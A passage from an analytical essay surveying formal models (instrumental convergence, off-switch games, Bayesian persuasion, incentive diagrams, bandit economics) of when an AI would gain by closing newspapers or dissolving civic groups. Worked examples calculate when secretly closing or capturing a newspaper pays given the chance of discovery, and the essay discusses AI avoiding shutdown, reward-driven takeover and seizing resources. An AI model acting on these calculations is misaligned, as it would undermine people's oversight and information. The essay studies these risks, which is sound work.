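A group can also add to the AI's options. Suppose the association's members would run a public garden on the field, and nobody else would. Dissolving the association would then add the car park to the AI's options and remove the garden. This would help with the quarter of goals for which the car park is best, hinder the quarter for which the garden is best, and make no difference to the other half.

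### Lotteries, and positions that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney extends this kind of reasoning to choices with uncertain results. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. He then draws goals at random under three conditions. Swapping the values of two outcomes must leave a goal just as likely, no pattern of values may be ruled out in advance, and the agent must not be indifferent between all the outcomes.

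He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is certain to choose it. He then tests four ways of ranking positions by power.

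| Ranking | A position has more power when | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery that the other does, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It meets the test for inclusion after some relabelling of the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | It meets the test for interiority after some relabelling of the outcomes | Strict |

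Removing the association without giving anything up is a case of inclusion, because the AI keeps all its old lotteries and gains new ones. Removing a less predictable group would be a case of interiority. Suppose that whatever the AI chooses, protests have a 30% chance of replacing its choice with one of the three outcomes at random. The AI can then never raise the chance of any outcome above 80% or lower it below 10%. Removing the group would widen the AI's options in every direction, so it would gain something whatever its goal. Tarsney notes that an agent in that position would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the extra power. So an AI with an unknown goal is more likely to have a reason to remove a group that might disrupt anything than a group with one fixed objection.

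Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and in those cases all four rankings may fail to apply. Tarsney proves that other definitions would not fix this, because no ranking can cover every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will tend to choose.

His proof compares two positions, shown here with three outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and a coin toss decides between the other two. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects a value of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 4/5 from boosting a good one. A fussy agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/2 from ruling out a bad outcome and 3/5 from boosting its favourite. Which position most agents would choose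 therefore depends on whether agents tend to be easily pleased or fussy, and the definition of power does not determine that.

Closing a newspaper may well be a choice of this kind. An open newspaper can warn the AI about rare disasters, such as a mine shaft under the tram line, but closing it may make a single unpopular project more likely to go through. An AI that would be content with almost any project would tend to prefer keeping the newspaper open, while one set on the incinerator might prefer to close it.

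Tarsney thinks that convergence predicts more when an agent has a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for achieving any goal, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Many agents would therefore accept large sacrifices or risks to get it, unless they could expect to do very well without it. He expects convergence to predict much less about AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals are far from absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

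This matters for newspapers and associations mainly while an AI is still gaining such power, because they pose little threat to an AI that nobody can stop. Absolute power in Tarsney's sense also includes the ability to keep every newspaper open, so an AI that had it would not necessarily close any of them.

### What random goals can predict

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws an imaginary AI's desires at random but finds much less convergence than Bostrom claimed. For any two single acts, as many sets of desires favour one as favour the other. Gallow finds biases only towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's present desires, or allow more choices later, and none towards anything else on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. These biases make some choices more likely but don't guarantee what any particular AI will do.

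The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of his argument, Gallow considers an early action that allows more choices later. More plans begin with such an action, which makes it more likely, but it leaves more to chance, which makes it less likely. "I've no idea which of these biases will win out," he writes. An AI deciding whether to close a newspaper for good would face the same conflict. Closing it leaves less to chance if uninformed residents are easier to predict, but rules out anything the AI could have done with the newspaper later. Thorstad reports a similar argument from Gallow that an AI that disempowered people might lose options because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

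Thorstad objects to counting goals at all. He replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent might, for example, count sheep forever. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. A defender could reply that a clever agent would see that these states are all much the same. But if that is right, the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

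The veto example has the same weakness. Suppose the car park could be any of eight colours, and each colour counts as a separate outcome. The association now vetoes eight outcomes out of ten, and the share of goals that gain from its removal rises from a third to four fifths, although only the list of outcomes has changed. The example can show the direction of a veto's effect, but the fraction means little unless the outcomes differ in ways that an AI might care about.

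Thorstad also questions whether rearranging an agent's goals shows anything about the real agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would describe a man who enjoys robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would allow many more criminal rearrangements. But Thorstad could not easily have become any of those men, because his upbringing did not choose his values at random. Training does not choose an AI's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have anything close to random goals.

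This is little reassurance about newspapers, because the share of random goals that favour removal may not apply to a trained AI. That share would be too high an estimate for an AI that developers trained to respect a free press, and it could be far too low for one that a government trained to keep order. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so a bias can matter even if it doesn't guarantee the outcome.

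### A veto that threatens every goal

Clark tries to answer Gallow without counting goals. Suppose that an AI would achieve X if nobody intervened, that people will intervene with probability v, and that the AI loses L on average if they do. It can expect to achieve X − vL, so a lower v is better for it whatever its goal. Because this argument does not draw goals at random, it avoids the dispute about how to draw them. Clark concedes that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, and so does not predict what an AI will do.

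The argument applies quite directly to newspapers and associations. Clark separates people's capacity to intervene (having a switch that works) from their propensity to use it. Their propensity depends partly on what they know and how well they can coordinate, so a newspaper or an association could raise v.

Whether the AI should do anything about this depends on a comparison of costs, for which Clark gives a formula:

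Net gain = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, Δ is how much success reduces the AI's expected loss, and c is what the AI gives up by trying. With probability p, the attempt provokes people to intervene, and the AI then loses d′ instead of the loss d = vL that it already expected. Suppose people have a 10% chance of intervening and the AI would lose 50 points if they did, so that d is 5. Closing the newspaper would halve d, saving 2.5 points. The attempt uses up half a point and has a 60% chance of success, but it also has a 20% chance of causing a scandal in which the AI loses 60 points. The net gain is 1.5 − 0.5 − 11, or −10 points, so the AI should leave the newspaper alone. If the chance of a scandal were only 1%, the AI would gain about 0.45 points by trying to close it.

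The argument assumes that the AI is "settled", meaning it doesn't expect human intervention to correct its mistakes. An AI that expects people to catch its mistakes is not settled, and interventions might help it on balance. The city's AI would not be settled if it had learned from the mine shaft that reporters notice things it misses. Clark also assumes that the goal takes time and needs the AI to keep running.

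Clark argues that a goal requiring people to be well off gives only partial protection. An AI with this goal would not destroy humanity, but it might still manipulate the few people who can switch it off, because their loss is small compared with the whole population's welfare. The goal would rule this out if it treated people's informed control over the AI as part of their welfare, or as something the AI must never violate. People may leave an AI alone because they can see what it does and are satisfied, or because it has degraded their information or their ability to coordinate. Clark distinguishes these two cases. An independent newspaper helps people tell which one they are in.

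This seems a good reply to Gallow for a settled AI whose overseers could stop it at any time and for any reason. Clark admits that the claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are met. The reply is much weaker for groups with narrower powers; for example, the association that can veto only the car park does not hinder an AI that wants the depot.

### When the other side has goals too

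The association in the example vetoes the car park whatever the AI wants. Real opponents try to find out what an AI is planning and block it, so a better model would give them goals and choices of their own. midco and TurnTrout (2021), two users of the forum LessWrong, set out to build one in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, partly to work out when AIs would disempower people.

A related post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. For games in which all players receive the same payoff, the project had only a partial result, that POWER is not scarce in the relevant sense. The post treats these games as the two extremes of a general relationship between how well the players' goals agree and how scarce power is. The constant-sum result is close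 to obvious, since a player who does better leaves less for the others. But it shows that models with one agent leave out the effect of agreement between goals.

In the playing field example, it makes a large difference whether the residents agree with the AI. Suppose the association must strike one of the three projects off the list, and the AI then chooses between the other two. The AI again values each project at a random number between 0 and 1, so with all three available it would get 3/4 on average. Residents who want the opposite of what the AI wants, and who know its goal, will strike off its favourite. The AI then gets its second choice, worth 1/2 on average, so whatever its goal, it gains from dissolving the association if doing so has no downside. Residents who share the AI's goal and know how the projects compare will strike off the worst one, so the AI still gets its favourite.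 Residents who know nothing will strike one off at random, which leaves the AI with 2/3 on average.

If the newspaper is the residents' only source of this information, closing it makes informed residents ignorant. The AI would gain from this if the residents oppose it completely, going from 1/2 to 2/3, but would lose if they share its goal, going from 3/4 to 2/3.

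## Models of information: when a rival source helps or hinders an AI

In the playing field example, the newspaper informed only the residents, because the AI already knew everything it needed. When a newspaper also informs the AI, the AI has to weigh what it learns from the stories against what the residents do after reading them.

### What the AI can learn

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. Suppose the city's AI has to choose between two tram routes. The short route is worth 10 points if the ground is solid and −20 if there is a mine shaft underneath. The AI thinks there is a 20% chance of a shaft. The long route is safe and worth 3 points. If the AI has to choose now, it takes the short route and expects 4 points. If a reporter will look for the shaft first, the AI can take the short route when there is no shaft and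 the long route when there is one. It then expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3, or 8.6 points, so the reporter is worth 4.6 points to it.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that this value is never negative. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sketches the theorem, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Σ P(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f)

Here f stands for any action open to the agent, EU for its expected utility and E for something the agent might learn. The right-hand side is the best the agent can expect if it chooses now. The left-hand side is the average of the best it could expect after learning each E, weighted by the probability of learning that E. The agent cannot expect to do worse by learning, because it can ignore what it learns. For the same reason, Tarsney counts gathering information as one way of gaining power.

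The reporter's information can still have zero value to the AI. If a shaft would reduce the short route's value only to 5 points, the AI would take that route whatever the reporter found.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Neth doubts that real AIs will meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an agent that isn't sure it will update correctly can have good reason to refuse information. But an AI can refuse information from a newspaper by not reading it, so these exceptions don't give it a reason to close the newspaper.

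The theorem also assumes that learning changes the agent's beliefs but not its options or their value. A newspaper breaks this assumption, because the residents read it too and may stop the AI from building either route. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that shared information can leave every player worse off when their interests conflict, but that more information helps in a class of games that includes those where all players have the same payoff.

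### Letting people decide

An AI that wanted what was best for the residents, but wasn't sure what that was, would have a reason to keep them informed. This idea is based on a model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot considering an action can take it without asking, propose it and let a human either allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but doesn't know whether the action is good. A rational human allows the action only if it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by letting the human decide, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

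Suppose an AI of this kind is considering an incinerator that is worth 10 points to the residents if it is clean and −10 if it is not. The residents know whether it is clean.

| AI's confidence that it is clean | Build without asking | Let residents decide | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gain shrinks as the AI becomes more confident and disappears when the AI is certain. It also disappears if the AI does not care about the residents. For example, an AI that gets 10 points for any finished incinerator, clean or not, expects 10 points from building without asking. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the residents will allow the incinerator, it expects only 6 points from letting them decide.

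The residents may also make mistakes. If they give the wrong answer with probability e, and the AI's confidence is p, letting them decide is worth 10(p − e) points and building without asking is worth 10(2p − 1). The AI should let them decide only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning it thinks they are less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

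This gives the AI a reason to keep the newspaper open. Suppose the AI is 60% confident, and the residents are wrong 5% of the time with a newspaper and 30% of the time without one. Letting the residents decide is worth 5.5 points with the newspaper and 3 without it, so the newspaper is worth 2.5 points to the AI. If the AI is 90% confident, letting the residents decide is worth 8.5 points with the newspaper. Without it, the AI would decide for itself and get 8 points, so the newspaper is worth only 0.5 points.

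Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Gain from asking = σ² × (responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the AI)

Responsiveness measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its true value rises. A good newspaper would increase responsiveness, while rumours might reduce it.

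However, the result is fragile. Neth imagines an assistant, Rob, that thinks booking an expensive hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she will like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth adds that designers turned to uncertain AIs because they found it hard to specify people's preferences correctly, and that giving an AI the right starting beliefs about those preferences would probably be just as hard.

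Rob could also listen to Alice and then ignore her. Neth therefore distinguishes learning, which leaves an agent all its options, from deferring, which means giving some up. Good's theorem covers only learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, consult them, and decide for itself. In the city, the AI could abolish the residents' veto and use opinion polls instead.

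*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an AI and a human different private information, and finds that this can lead the AI to avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. Better communication never lowers their shared payoff, but adding a limited channel can make the AI defer less often. So even if an AI and the public want the same things, a newspaper might improve their results without making the AI defer to the public more.

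### Hiding things from people in order to help them

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an AI that shares a person's goals would ever interfere with what that person sees. Often it would help the person see more. In one of their examples, an AI installs software on a machine that keeps no record of errors. The best plan is for the AI to turn on error logging, so that the person can see whether the installation failed before running an experiment. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI knows nothing the person doesn't, there is always a best plan in which it hides nothing.

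An AI with private knowledge may have a reason to hide information from a person. Suppose a person asks for a list of available software versions, and only the AI knows which of them will work on the machine. If it can't explain this, it can help by removing the versions that won't work from the list. It no longer has this reason if it can effortlessly tell the person everything it knows in a form the person understands.

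Human error provides another reason. Suppose a person must choose between two settings, one worthless and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual lists the exact values, and a short summary identifies only the better setting. If people make more mistakes when the options seem close in value, they can do better with the summary. At one error rate that Emmons and colleagues use, the person averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

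The model gives little support for extending this reasoning to an AI that replaces a newspaper with its own digest. The benefit in the example is small, and the AI can provide only the summary or the manual, whereas in practice it could provide both. A newspaper also contains things the AI doesn't know. In a simulated shopping game, Emmons and colleagues found that an AI with more private information had a stronger incentive to hide products, but hiding them also destroyed information only the human had.

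### Persuasion with and without a newspaper

The city's AI needs the residents' approval, but its goal does not depend on whether they are right to give it. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published the standard model of this situation, known as Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. In the model, a sender decides what information to produce. The receiver understands how the sender produced it, updates their beliefs and then acts. The numbers below are illustrative.

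Suppose 30% of the AI's projects are sound. The residents know this but can't tell which ones, and they approve a project if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. With no further information, they reject everything. The AI can run a safety test on each project. It has commitment, meaning it announces in advance how strict the test is and cannot change or hide the results.

With a perfect test, the residents would approve only the 30% of projects that are sound. The AI can get more approved with a laxer test that passes every sound project and three in seven of the unsound ones. Then 60% of projects pass, and half of those are sound, which is just enough for the residents to approve them. No test could get more than 60% approved, because at least half of the approved projects have to be sound and only 30% of all projects are.

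The residents gain nothing from this test. If they had rejected every project, they would have been right about 70% of them. With the lax test, they wrongly approve 30% of projects, so they are still right about 70%.

Now suppose a newspaper investigates each project with probability q and publishes the truth. The residents still approve all the sound projects but reject the unsound ones that the newspaper exposes. The AI wins approval for a share 0.6 − 0.3q of its projects, which is 45% if the newspaper investigates half of them. Closing the newspaper would therefore gain the AI 0.3q approvals per project, all for unsound projects that the residents would approve by mistake.

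Without commitment, the AI can only announce that a project is sound. It would say so about any project, so the residents ignore it. They approve nothing if there is no newspaper, but if there is one, they approve the sound projects it investigates, which make up a share 0.3q of all projects. The AI now loses 0.3q approvals per project by closing the newspaper.

The residents' starting opinion also matters. If 60% of projects were sound, the residents would approve every project without a report, and a newspaper could only reduce the AI's approvals.

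| Situation | Approval with newspaper | Approval without | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical residents, AI has commitment | 0.6 − 0.3q | 0.6 | +0.3q |
| Sceptical residents, no commitment | 0.3q | 0 | −0.3q |
| Trusting residents, no commitment | 1 − 0.4q | 1 | +0.4q |

So an AI has most reason to close a newspaper when people already believe what the AI tells them or already like what it does. An AI that nobody believes needs someone else to confirm that its good projects are good.

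An AI might make its commitment to a test credible through published code, records that outsiders can inspect, or a long history of accurate reports. But residents may rely on the newspaper to check that the test is no laxer than the AI announced. Suppose that after the newspaper closes, they still trust the test only with probability r. The AI then gets an average of 0.6r approvals per project, which is more than the 0.6 − 0.3q it gets with the newspaper open only if r is greater than 1 − q/2. If the newspaper investigates half the projects (q = 0.5), the AI would need to be more than 75% sure of keeping the residents' trust.

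### Rivals with their own agenda

The newspaper in the illustration has no aims of its own, but a rival such as a residents' association that wants to stop every project would choose what to investigate and how. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) extends the model to several senders with different aims.

Their result requires each sender to be able to bring about any more informative outcome by itself, whatever the others reveal. If this holds, adding senders never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative, because any sender who would benefit from revealing more will do so, and no sender can take back what another has revealed.

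But competition does not always help the audience. With more senders, people may learn about different things rather than simply learning more or less, and Gentzkow and Kamenica show that this can leave them worse off. If the senders can choose only from a small set of tests, they may reveal less when they compete than when they collude. Li and Norman, whom Gentzkow and Kamenica cite, find that adding a sender can also reduce information when the senders act one after another.

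The model also assumes that people can absorb any amount of information without effort, so no sender can drown out another with useless messages. The model therefore covers neither an AI that floods residents' screens nor one that closes a newspaper. It can still show how much a sender may lose by having a rival, and therefore how much it would gain by removing one.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested a simple version of the theory on 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box with three red and seven blue balls, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour. A sender, who earned money whenever the receiver guessed red, chose a perfect detector, a noisy detector, or none. The noisy detector always reported red balls correctly but reported 20% of blue balls as red. Some sessions had a second sender, who wanted the receiver to guess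 blue and chose a detector after seeing the first sender's result.

With one sender, people behaved much as the theory predicts. Senders chose the noisy detector 66% of the time, and receivers who saw it report red followed it about 86% of the time. Receivers guessed right 86% of the time with one sender and 93% with two. A receiver who reasoned perfectly from the same information would have guessed right 87.9% of the time with one sender and 95.6% with two.

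The first senders still chose the noisy detector most often, although in theory competition should have made them always use the perfect detector, which would have brought the figure to 100%. Wu and Ye attribute 73% of the improvement to the information that the second senders added and 27% to the first senders' behaviour. If newspapers work the same way, most of their benefit to residents comes from their own stories, and the rest from making the AI's reports more honest. An AI that closed a newspaper would then immediately remove most of that benefit, even if its own reports stayed as honest as before.

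### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

The persuasion model assumes that the AI wants approval, and therefore that the residents' opinions matter to it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) offer a way to check whether those opinions matter to other AIs. They draw a diagram that includes the AI's decision and the score it is trying to maximise, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An AI has an *instrumental control incentive* on something if its decision's influence on that thing, considered apart from the decision's other effects, makes a difference to its score. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the score.

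One example is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

In the city, the chain runs from the decision to close the newspaper, through what residents read and think, to their approvals. For an AI that calculates digits of pi, the chain might run through residents' opinions to a vote on the AI's electricity supply, and then to the number of digits it calculates. If nobody could cut off the AI's power, the vote would no longer affect the number of digits. We can therefore use the diagram to check the first two premises of the argument for removal, that the AI's success depends on other people and that what they do depends on what they learn.

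This method cannot check the other premises. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how strong an incentive is. It also doesn't show in which direction the AI would want to exert its influence. An AI with an incentive to influence opinions might close the newspaper, or it might give the reporters a tour of its cleanest incinerator. The method also leaves out side effects. An AI that demolished the newspaper's office to build a tram depot would end the newspaper without any incentive to change what people think.

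The diagram suggests a possible remedy. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Designers could likewise reward the city's AI for the approvals that residents would have given before it did anything. The AI would then have no reason to close the newspaper, but it would also have little reason to listen to residents who had read it. If a reporter found a mine shaft and residents turned against the tram, the AI would still be rewarded for the approval they would have given without knowing about the shaft.

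### An AI that wants the reward itself

In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results. They might reward the city's AI for each approval, but it could learn to pursue the reward instead of the approvals. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) considers what an extremely capable system of this kind would do. The paper starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. AIXI would eventually work out that its reward depends on, for example, which key someone presses on a certain computer. If it could find a plan to take over the world, neutralise everyone who might interfere and give itself the maximum reward from then on, it would carry it out.

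An AI with a takeover plan would have little use for a newspaper. It would no longer need approvals to earn its reward, so it would not care about mine shafts, and the newspaper would matter mainly because it might warn people about the plan. This AI would have a much stronger reason to remove the newspaper than the city's AI has, but only if there were a takeover plan it could find and carry out. Without one, it would have to go on earning its reward by winning approvals.

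Cohen and colleagues designed an exception called BoMAI. It would run on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it would try to maximise only the reward it receives before the door opens. The operator will have given all of that reward before BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, so BoMAI would gain nothing by closing a newspaper. The proof requires an assumption about which explanations the system will come to believe, and it applies only after the system has had enough experience. Like AIXI, BoMAI would need far too much computation to run.

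The drawback of the sealed room is that the operator can't phone a colleague or look anything up while the door is closed. The design in effect cuts one person off from rival sources so that the AI has no reason to cut off anyone else. BoMAI could still have an incentive to mislead the operator, since the operator's opinion determines the reward.

### Adding up the gains and losses

The persuasion example left out what the AI learns from the newspaper. Suppose the newspaper explains what is wrong with each unsound project it exposes, while the AI's own test only gives a pass or a fail. The AI can repair a fraction f of the exposed projects in time to win approval for them. With commitment and sceptical residents, its approval rate while the newspaper is open becomes:

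0.6 − 0.3q + 0.7qf

Without the newspaper, the rate is still 0.6. Closing the newspaper therefore raises approvals only if 0.7f is less than 0.3, which means the AI can repair fewer than about 43% of the problems. This threshold does not depend on q, because a newspaper that investigates more projects causes the AI to lose more approvals but also helps it repair more projects, in the same proportion.

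Closing the newspaper also takes effort, and people may find out. Suppose the AI proposes ten projects a year, the newspaper investigates half of them, and the AI can repair a fifth of the problems it reads about. The AI wins 5.2 approvals with the newspaper and 6 without it. Suppose also that the effort of closing the newspaper is equivalent to losing 0.2 approvals, and that if residents discover what the AI did, they stop trusting its tests and approve nothing that year. Closing the newspaper is then worthwhile for the AI only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

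| Case | Approvals with newspaper | Approvals without, less cost, if undiscovered | Removal pays if the chance of discovery is |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5.2 | 5.8 | below 10% |
| Newspaper investigates every project | 4.4 | 5.8 | below 23% |
| Newspaper investigates one project in ten | 5.84 | 5.8 | never low enough |
| AI can repair two fifths of the problems | 5.9 | 5.8 | never low enough |
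| AI has no commitment | 2.2 | −0.2 | never low enough |

These figures depend on invented numbers, but the pattern is plausible. The newspaper in most danger investigates a great deal but tells the AI little that it can use. If the newspaper investigated very little, closing it wouldn't be worth the AI's effort, and if the AI could act on its findings, the AI would have a reason to keep it open.

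Capturing the newspaper again serves the AI better than removing it. If the AI secretly took over the newspaper, kept the reporters at work and stopped them from publishing anything about its projects, it could fix the problems they found and still use its lax test. It would win about 6.4 approvals before costs. If capture cost the same as removal, it would be worthwhile at any chance of discovery below about 16%. The reporters might talk, though, which would make discovery more likely.

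The chance of discovery also depends on who is left to report what happened. If a city has ten newspapers, nine can report the closure of the tenth and will probably still expose most of the same projects. Closing one would therefore be risky and achieve little. A city's last newspaper is in much more danger, because closing it would achieve more and no other paper could report it.

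## Economic models: when independent people are worth keeping

The persuasion examples treat residents only as readers and voters, but residents also grow food, repair trams and write software. An AI that wants some of what they produce has a reason to keep them alive and working. Economists have long used similar reasoning to explain why strong rulers do not always take everything from weak subjects. This reasoning is the best case for expecting a powerful AI to leave people alone, but it is much less clear that it gives the AI a reason to leave their newspapers alone.

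### An AI that wants zinc

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, grants most of what AI pessimists assume. The AI in his models is superintelligent, gives no weight to human welfare, and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc to make them, and can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it.

In the simplest version, people can still punish the AI through their government, for instance by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI gains more by stealing than by buying unless people punish it. But people also lose something when they punish the AI. If they would lose more than the theft took from them, they will let the theft go unpunished, and an AI that knows this will steal. So the AI buys its zinc only when the threat of punishment is credible, and it may still get away with thefts too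 small to be worth punishing.

Thompson then supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that several equally strong AIs each control a region. People who lose their zinc to the local AI can move some of their production to a region where another AI takes less. If the local AI cares enough about the future, it "skims" some zinc every year so that people stay, instead of stealing everything once and driving them away.

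### Bandits who settle down

People may have nowhere to go, because one AI dominates the rest or because the AIs collude. For this case, Thompson borrows a theory of government from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson discusses Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who used his army to suppress bandits. Warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

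In Olson's account, a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, so people in his path have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit, who controls all the theft in one territory, can collect more over time by taking a regular share and protecting the people who pay it. He has an *encompassing interest* in them, meaning a stake in their output that gives him a reason not to ruin them. Olson compares him to a rancher looking after cattle. How much he will invest depends on the size of his stake. A ruler who collects a third of all income gets back only a third of any increase, so he will build a road only if it raises total income by at least three times its cost.

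Thompson's dominant AI faces the same choice between seizing and taxing. Let S be its one-off gain from seizing everything, T its gain per period from taxing, and s its gain per period after a seizure, when people have little reason to produce more than they need. Later gains count for less, by a discount factor of δ per period. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1− δ). Taxing is therefore at least as good when:

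δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The threshold is 60/90, or 0.67, so the AI taxes if it values next year's gains at least two thirds as much as this year's. Now suppose machines have replaced most of what people used to produce, and taxing them brings in only 12. The threshold rises to 88/90, or 0.98. An AI that discounts next year's gains by 5% would tax people in the first situation and seize everything in the second.

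Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. But an AI that could last forever may still lose power. Suppose it cares equally about every future year but has a 5% chance each year of losing control to people or to another AI. It should then multiply next year's gains by 0.95, just as an impatient AI would. Olson makes a similar point about kings. A ruler who expects to last only one more year gains by confiscating anything worth more than a year's tax on it, so Olson thinks subjects had good reason to be sincere when they shouted "long live the king".

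Thompson sees this as a warning for AI designers. Some researchers have proposed giving AIs short-term goals so they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. In his model, a short-sighted AI that is already powerful will seize everything. The warning seems right, though an AI with short-term goals may also be less likely to become that powerful.

Another problem is that the theory treats rulers as if they were running a business. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects to Olson on these grounds and names Stalin and Mao as rulers who do not fit. The theory fits an AI that wants zinc better than it fits Stalin, but it fits the AI in the city badly. That AI wants approvals, and poor residents can approve a tram as easily as rich ones.

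### Land, matter and wages

The threshold makes sense only if taxing brings in more per period than the AI could get after a seizure. It may not if the AI wants the land and matter more than it wants what people make with them. If the AI could cover the land with its own solar panels and factories, its income after a seizure, s, might be 50 per period, while the tax, T, was still 40. It would then seize everything however patient it was, and more patience would make seizure more attractive. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the same limit on trade in their model.

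Thompson thinks people will still have something worth taxing because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might hire them to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power to search for prime numbers.

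The principle shows that trade can bring gains, but it does not set a floor on wages. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, a lot depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need specialised computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could hire people and pay them in food and electricity. But suppose the AI is short of energy, which people do need, and its robots can do a day's maintenance with one kilowatt-hour. It would not pay a person more than one kilowatt-hour for the same work, but a person's daily food contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

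Comparative advantage also explains only why trade is better than no trade. The lawyer can't seize the accountant's house, but an AI might be able to seize what people own. It could buy land and metals from people for a while, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would protect people only until they had sold those resources. After that, people would have to live by selling their labour.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to rob them, and that if it harmed them in some other way, such as by polluting, they could pay it to stop. But people would probably have nothing to offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

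### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take anything from people, so it has no stake in their future. If people produce a large surplus of zinc, the AI will steal it. But they can choose to produce only enough for themselves, which leaves hardly anything to steal. The AI must then either ignore them or pay them in advance to produce more.

The AI pays in advance if β ≥ I/E, where I is what it gains by ignoring people, E is what it gains from the trade, and β is its discount factor for the wait. If the trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, it pays in advance as long as β is at least 0.6. Thompson adapted this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

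The result is surprising because the AI is far stronger than the people it pays. However, the model ends as soon as people hand over the zinc, so the AI never gets a chance to take its payment back. The threat also covers only things that people have yet to produce, such as next year's zinc, and not the mine itself.

### Legal rights for AIs

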